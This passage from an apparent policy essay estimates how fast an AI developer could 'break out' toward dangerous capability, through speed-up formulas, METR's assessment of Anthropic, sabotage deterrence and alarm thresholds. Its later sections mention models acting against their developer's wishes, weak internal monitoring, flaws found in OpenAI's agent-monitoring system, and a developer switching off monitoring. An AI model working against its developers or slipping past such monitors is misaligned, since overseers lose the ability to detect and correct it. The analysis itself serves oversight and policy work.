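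MIRI's stricter agreement would lengthen breakout time for everyone who complies, but it would also make a small secret stash of chips more valuable. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips would be a tiny fraction of the world's computing power. If governments had dismantled most of the world's AI chips, someone who secretly kept 100,000 might have more computing power than anyone else.

### Sabotage instead of an agreement

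In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that does not need a treaty. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one country came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and knowing this, no country would have much reason to try. The rivals might start with spying and covert interference, move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres.

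The three men thought this already roughly described the strategic situation, because a powerful government would be unlikely to wait while a rival gained lasting control over it. Their proposal has no numerical limit comparable to one year or 10²⁴ operations. But a government would still have to estimate how long its rival would take to reach dominance, because it must act early enough for sabotage to work without attacking a project that may have posed no danger.

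Uncertainty makes this choice much harder. Suppose a government needs four months to decide on sabotage and carry it out, and its estimates of a rival's remaining time could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. To be sure of acting in time, it must begin when its best estimate falls to 12 months. At that point the rival might be anywhere from four months to three years from dominance.

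Critics worry that even fairly good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms when real dashes for dominance are rare. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 assessments of rival AI projects, 50 concern a project that really is close to dominance. If analysts recognise 90% of those and wrongly raise the alarm in 10% of the others, they produce 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. About two-thirds of attacks launched on such alarms would be mistakes.

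Inspectors could reduce mistakes but not eliminate them. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, supports an international inspectorate and thinks the supply of advanced chips is easier to monitor than nuclear supply chains because one company, TSMC, makes most of them. Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. The United States and Israel broadly agreed about Iran's enrichment programme but still appeared to disagree about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. In AI, inspectors might be able to track the ten largest data centres but not the largest thousand, and they might miss a company switching off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research.

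Brundage adds that an important change in an AI system could conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds, though the most dangerous work might take months. If the decisive step took hours, a government could not wait for evidence that it had begun. The government would have to attack earlier, based on a forecast of what its rival might do, or accept the risk.

The critics' other main objection is that sabotaging an AI project differs from the threat behind mutual assured destruction, which is to retaliate after an unmistakable nuclear attack. Sabotage is preventive, and its target may only be doing ordinary commercial research. A country that expected sabotage could hide its data centres or spread the work among them, which would make the next estimate of its breakout time less reliable. It could also try to finish before its rivals acted. If it had nuclear weapons, it might respond to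 an attack on its data centres with force.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended that governments agree in advance on how each kind of action would be answered, keep large data centres away from cities and allow some inspection. Those steps would help, and covertly ruining a training run would be far less dangerous than bombing a building. But Iran's experience is discouraging, because the attacks of June 2025 ended the inspections that had made it possible to calculate its breakout time.

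## Estimating an AI developer's breakout time

A breakout calculation for uranium divides the enrichment work still to be done by the speed of the centrifuges. An equivalent calculation for an AI developer needs a distance and a speed. Let G be the distance from today's capability to a specified dangerous one, in years of progress at the pace human researchers would manage without AI help. Let s be the factor by which automation speeds up their research. Better AI systems may raise s, so it depends on g, the distance already covered. Each small step dg takes dg / s(g), and breakout time is the sum of the steps:

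T = ∫ dg / s(g), from g = 0 to g = G

If s never changes, this is simply G / s. If s starts at s₀ and grows with progress as s₀ × e^(kg), where k sets the rate of growth, then

T = (1 − e^(−kG)) / (k × s₀)

These invented inputs show how the formula behaves:

| Distance G | Speed-up s | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Always 2 | 18 months |
| 3 years | Starts at 2, grows as e^(0.5g) | About 9 months |
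| 3 years | Starts at 5, grows as e^(0.5g) | Under 4 months |

In the second case, research gets about 65% faster with every year's worth of human-pace progress and ends up at nine times the human pace.

The calculation requires the value of s during a breakout. That value could be higher than any measured beforehand, because the developer could switch off monitoring and move the chips its customers use to research.

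### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate was based on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

The rise is striking, but 26% is a share of the work, not a value of s. If Claude did its share instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, a project would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35. The true speed-up could be higher, because Claude may also help people with the work they lead. It could be lower if checking Claude's work takes a lot of their time, or if Claude mostly does things nobody would have bothered to do before. As a reader of Redwood Research's blog pointed out, all such shares ignore how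 AI changes the work a company chooses to do.

The same problem affects counts of computer code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. If people wrote the remaining fifth at their old speed and nothing else took time, development would be five times as fast. But according to a guess in a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. The Decoder reports that code review, which people still do, has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

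Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reached a higher estimate using the amount of code written at Anthropic. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. If half of their work had been something other than coding, and each piece of code had still required the same amount of that other work, even instant coding could at most have doubled their output. The eightfold rise exceeds that limit, and all of Kwa's models therefore imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. The weakest point of the argument is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. A commenter on Kwa's note suggested that faster coding may let people test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

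Even a reliable estimate of researchers' productivity would have to be converted into a speed of progress, because progress also depends on computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares three views of how to do this. The last two columns below assume that productivity rises fourfold, that the speed of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, and that G is 3 years.

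| Source of the conversion | Productivity gain needed to double progress | Speed-up from a fourfold gain | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5 times | 1.8 | 20 months |
| AI Futures Project's model | About 8 times | 1.6 | 23 months |
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 1.3 | 28 months |

The fourfold gain is doubtful. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

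### Measuring the speed directly

The best public evidence on s is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

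The estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. If G is 3 years and growth doesn't accelerate further, breakout time ranges from 33 months (at a ratio of 1.1) to 12 months (at 2.9).

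When METR included other developers' models, the result fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations with different implications. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent acceleration look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration AI caused. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the reason, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI's contribution would make s about 1.8. The difference between 1.8 and 2 matters little for a breakout starting today. The cause matters more for predicting future breakout times, since a speed-up that comes from AI may grow as the AI improves.

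Progress can accelerate without much automation. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models, which work through problems step by step. Nearly all of METR's baseline period came after that jump, so G has to use the same baseline as s. A distance of 3 years at the older pace would be only about 1.6 years at the newer one. Dividing 3 years by 2 would give 18 months, but the correct answer would be about nine and a half months.

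Another measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the earlier doubling time as seven months, which makes the recent growth about 1.9 times as fast. This matches METR's result for Anthropic, but the match is weaker support than it looks, because time horizons measure what models can do, which could improve faster for reasons other than automated research.

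Tests of research skill have had mixed results. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), models and human experts chose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, and the same coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of the 24 experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The Next Web reported that in Anthropic's own trial, Claude matched a human researcher's choice of next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

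In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and found much weaker performance. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

These results are compatible, because a model can be excellent at choosing the next experiment when the goal is clear and still need a person to decide which question is worth asking or whether the result is any good. This fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". This evidence supports a value of s around 2 today better than 5 or 10.

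### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

The growth rate k matters as much as today's speed, and evidence about it is much thinner. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from Forethought, discusses a model that borrows an equation from growth economics:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the computational efficiency of AI systems, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower the more that researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β shows how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power available for research, C, multiplied by A. The equation becomes

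dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With computing power fixed, progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β. If λ is larger by 0.2, each doubling of efficiency makes further progress about 15% faster, and if it is smaller by 0.2, about 13% slower. If efficiency triples in a normal year, as in Anthropic's illustration, the growth of e^(0.5g) in the opening example would require λ to exceed β by about 0.46, which is a large gap because λ cannot be more than 1. But the model covers only efficiency. AI systems could also become more intelligent, which might produce faster growth.

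If s grows exponentially from 2 and k is 0.5, breakout time stays below 12 months however large G is, because research becomes so fast that the later stretches take almost no time. Forethought's paper uses the same integral to find when a model of AI progress reaches infinite capability in a finite time. It treats such a result as a sign that the model will stop matching reality before then.

One likely reason is that improvement comes in steps, because an AI system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can do any research. The paper calls the time this takes the generation time, and argues that developers could never reduce it to zero. The next table repeats the example with a starting speed of 2 and k of 0.5, but research speeds up only when a new generation arrives.

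| Generation time | Breakout time, G = 3 | Breakout time, G = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.3 months | 11.4 months |
| 3 months | 11.1 months | 14.8 months |
| 6 months | 12.6 months | 17.3 months |

Waiting for each generation adds months to the breakout but does not make it slow, because real developers run several improvement loops at once. Replacing the most advanced chip-making process could take decades, developing a better method for the first stage of training takes months, and improving the software around a model can take seconds. According to the paper, the fastest loops would probably run out of gains quickly if nothing else improved.

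Limited computing power could slow a breakout by capping the speed of research. If a quarter of research time went to experiments that AI could not shorten, research could never go more than four times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. In the example that starts at 2, this cap adds only a month and a half to the breakout when G is 3, but more than eight months when G is 6. Limits on computing power therefore add the most time when the danger is still far away.

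Ege Erdil of Mechanize, who defends this objection, also argues that AI would have to observe a great deal of detail about the world that nobody can work out by reasoning. Erdil told Transformer in 2025 that models were very far from doing fairly simple software tasks by themselves. That claim looked wrong within a year, but the objection about computing power doesn't depend on it. In a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, which anyone planning for warning time would have to take seriously.

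*TasteVal* is relevant here because the models in it got more out of each experiment. If AI needed 2.3 times fewer experiments than people do, the ceiling in the example would rise from four to about nine. But results from eight tasks may not carry over to the largest training runs, which are also the hardest to avoid.

METR saw no clear bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) specifies that this finding covers the next year. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The calculation fairly describes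 what strong compounding would mean, but it doesn't show that k is large enough to produce it. The public can't check the evidence on bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted the details.

Better data might not settle the matter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that whether growth eventually explodes depends on the whole course of the feedback, so measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. For example, growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the one after looks explosive, but capability would never become infinite in a finite time if that pattern continued. This matters less for estimating breakout time, because a developer only needs to cover the distance G. At ten times the human pace, it would make a decade of human progress in a year without any explosion.

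### How far away the danger is

Measuring G in years of human-pace progress, rather than in points on a test, avoids having to choose a scale. That choice matters because the same progress can look steady on one scale and exponential on another. Chess programs' progress, for example, looks steady in their ratings but exponential in their odds of winning. But every leading developer now uses AI in its research, so analysts can no longer observe the unassisted pace and have to extrapolate it from the past.

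The larger difficulty is choosing the endpoint. OpenAI's Astra model has already reached the company's Critical level for cyberattack, so for that danger G is zero and there is no breakout time to estimate. Yet OpenAI may be years of human-paced research away from a system that could replace all its researchers. That milestone might also come too late to serve as the danger point. METR criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research, and so add to the danger, before fully automating it.

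A forecast can shift by decades depending on how its target is defined. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The people and the technology were the same, but the answers were 69 years apart. Both dates now look outdated, but the gap still illustrates the effect of the definition.

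The next table combines three invented values of G with speeds from METR's range. Where the speed grows, k is 0.5 and there is no wait between generations.

| Distance G | s = 1.3, constant | s = 2, constant | s starts at 2 and grows | s starts at 3 and grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 months | 6 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 3 years | 28 months | 18 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 6 years | 55 months | 36 months | 11 months | 8 months |

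If research doesn't accelerate further, breakout time is proportional to G, so raising G from one year to six makes it six times as long. If progress compounds quickly, the same change makes it only a little more than twice as long. People who agree that progress is compounding quickly could therefore agree that a breakout would take less than a year, even if they disagree about the point at which AI becomes dangerous.

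The estimates in the table range from three months to more than four and a half years, a factor of about 18. Before the strikes of June 2025, disagreements about centrifuge output or tails changed estimates of Iran's breakout time by a factor of about two.

### What outsiders could see and stop

A government also needs to estimate its warning time. METR's staff began work at Anthropic on 12 August and published their assessment on 5 November, 85 days later. In the fastest of the opening examples, a review of that length would take three-quarters of the breakout time.

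Outsiders without that access know much less, since they can test only the models that companies release. Even METR could not publish most of the evidence it had found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and, METR says, removed a majority of that evidence. Anthropic said it aimed to hold back information that could speed up other developers. An explanation of how one AI developer accelerated could indeed help the rest do the same. Inspectors of centrifuges rarely face this dilemma, because other countries can learn little about how to enrich uranium from the number of machines at Natanz.

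According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. Such a check would have helped detect a breakout, because moving chips from safety work to capabilities is one of the quickest ways to begin one.

Anthropic's public statements left out some of its doubts. Its August risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called exceeding 2 overall "plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private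 indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 changes an 18-month breakout time by about eight days, but it determines whether a policy threshold of 2 applies.

Detecting dangerous behaviour by the models themselves is no easier. In October 2026, METR published a review of another part of the same risk report, on models that act against their developer's wishes. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, and it had come to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

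Reporting laws would help only in some cases. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and starting in January 2027, New York will require them to do so within 72 hours. These deadlines are short enough to be useful, but a developer that doubled the speed of its research without an accident would have no incident to report.

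OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In the warning-time inequality, this reduces the time to act almost to zero, as long as OpenAI is willing to give the order. The system is good protection against a model or an experiment that gets out of control, but it offers almost no protection if the company itself has chosen to break out. In that case, a government would first have to discover the breakout, decide to stop it, and make the company comply.

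### Ranges, trends and alarm levels

A single estimate of an AI developer's breakout time would not be defensible today. An estimate of nine months would depend on values of G and k chosen by judgement, and other reasonable values would give three months or four years. The full range reflects this uncertainty but is too wide to be a basis for negotiating limits, which is how the Iran talks used breakout time. A government can still compare the short end with the time it needs to respond. If detecting, deciding and acting would take six months, a range that starts at three months is enough reason to improve detection, whatever the long end is.

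A trend in breakout time is easier to defend because it requires less agreement about G. For any given distance and growth rate, doubling the starting speed halves the breakout time. Distance also shrinks as research goes on. By METR's main index, Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace in the last year. If a danger was 5 years away at the start of that year and research ran at the human pace, breakout time was 60 months. A year later, the distance would be 3 years, and at twice the pace breakout time would be 18 months. The 5-year figure is invented, but breakout time would have fallen by more than half from any starting distance.

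A trend is meaningful only if the same people take the same measurements regularly. METR notes that this is getting harder because Anthropic's models are reaching the top of many of the tests. Forethought's paper suggests also requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. A company already knows these times, and an inspector could check them against its records. A sudden fall in them would be a warning even if nobody agreed on how to measure intelligence.

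Solving the formula for speed gives an alarm level. Suppose governments need 12 months to respond. The next table shows the speed at which breakout time falls to 12 months.

| Distance G | Alarm speed with no further growth | Alarm speed with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 1.6 |
| 6 years | 6 | 1.9 |
| Any greater distance | More than 6 | 1.9 to 2 |

If progress compounds at that rate, the alarm should be set between 1.6 and 2 times the human pace for any danger at least 3 years away. An alarm at twice the human pace is then defensible even if people don't agree on the danger point, though it would be slightly late for the nearer dangers. If progress doesn't compound, the same alarm would sound too early, which is the less harmful mistake as long as it leads to closer inspection and not to an attack or a permanent ban.

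Anthropic's policy already has a threshold at a doubling of progress, but the exact level is hard to apply because plausible values for the multiplier range from 1.3 to 3. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed it, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

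A better rule would trigger an alarm when evaluators can no longer rule out that the speed has reached the chosen level. Under that rule, the alarm for Anthropic should have sounded by July, four months before METR published its estimate. The rule would produce more false alarms, so the first response should impose little burden and be easy to reverse, such as monthly outside measurements and full access to records of how the company uses its chips. Governments could reserve a halt for a higher level, or for a developer that refused the measurements.
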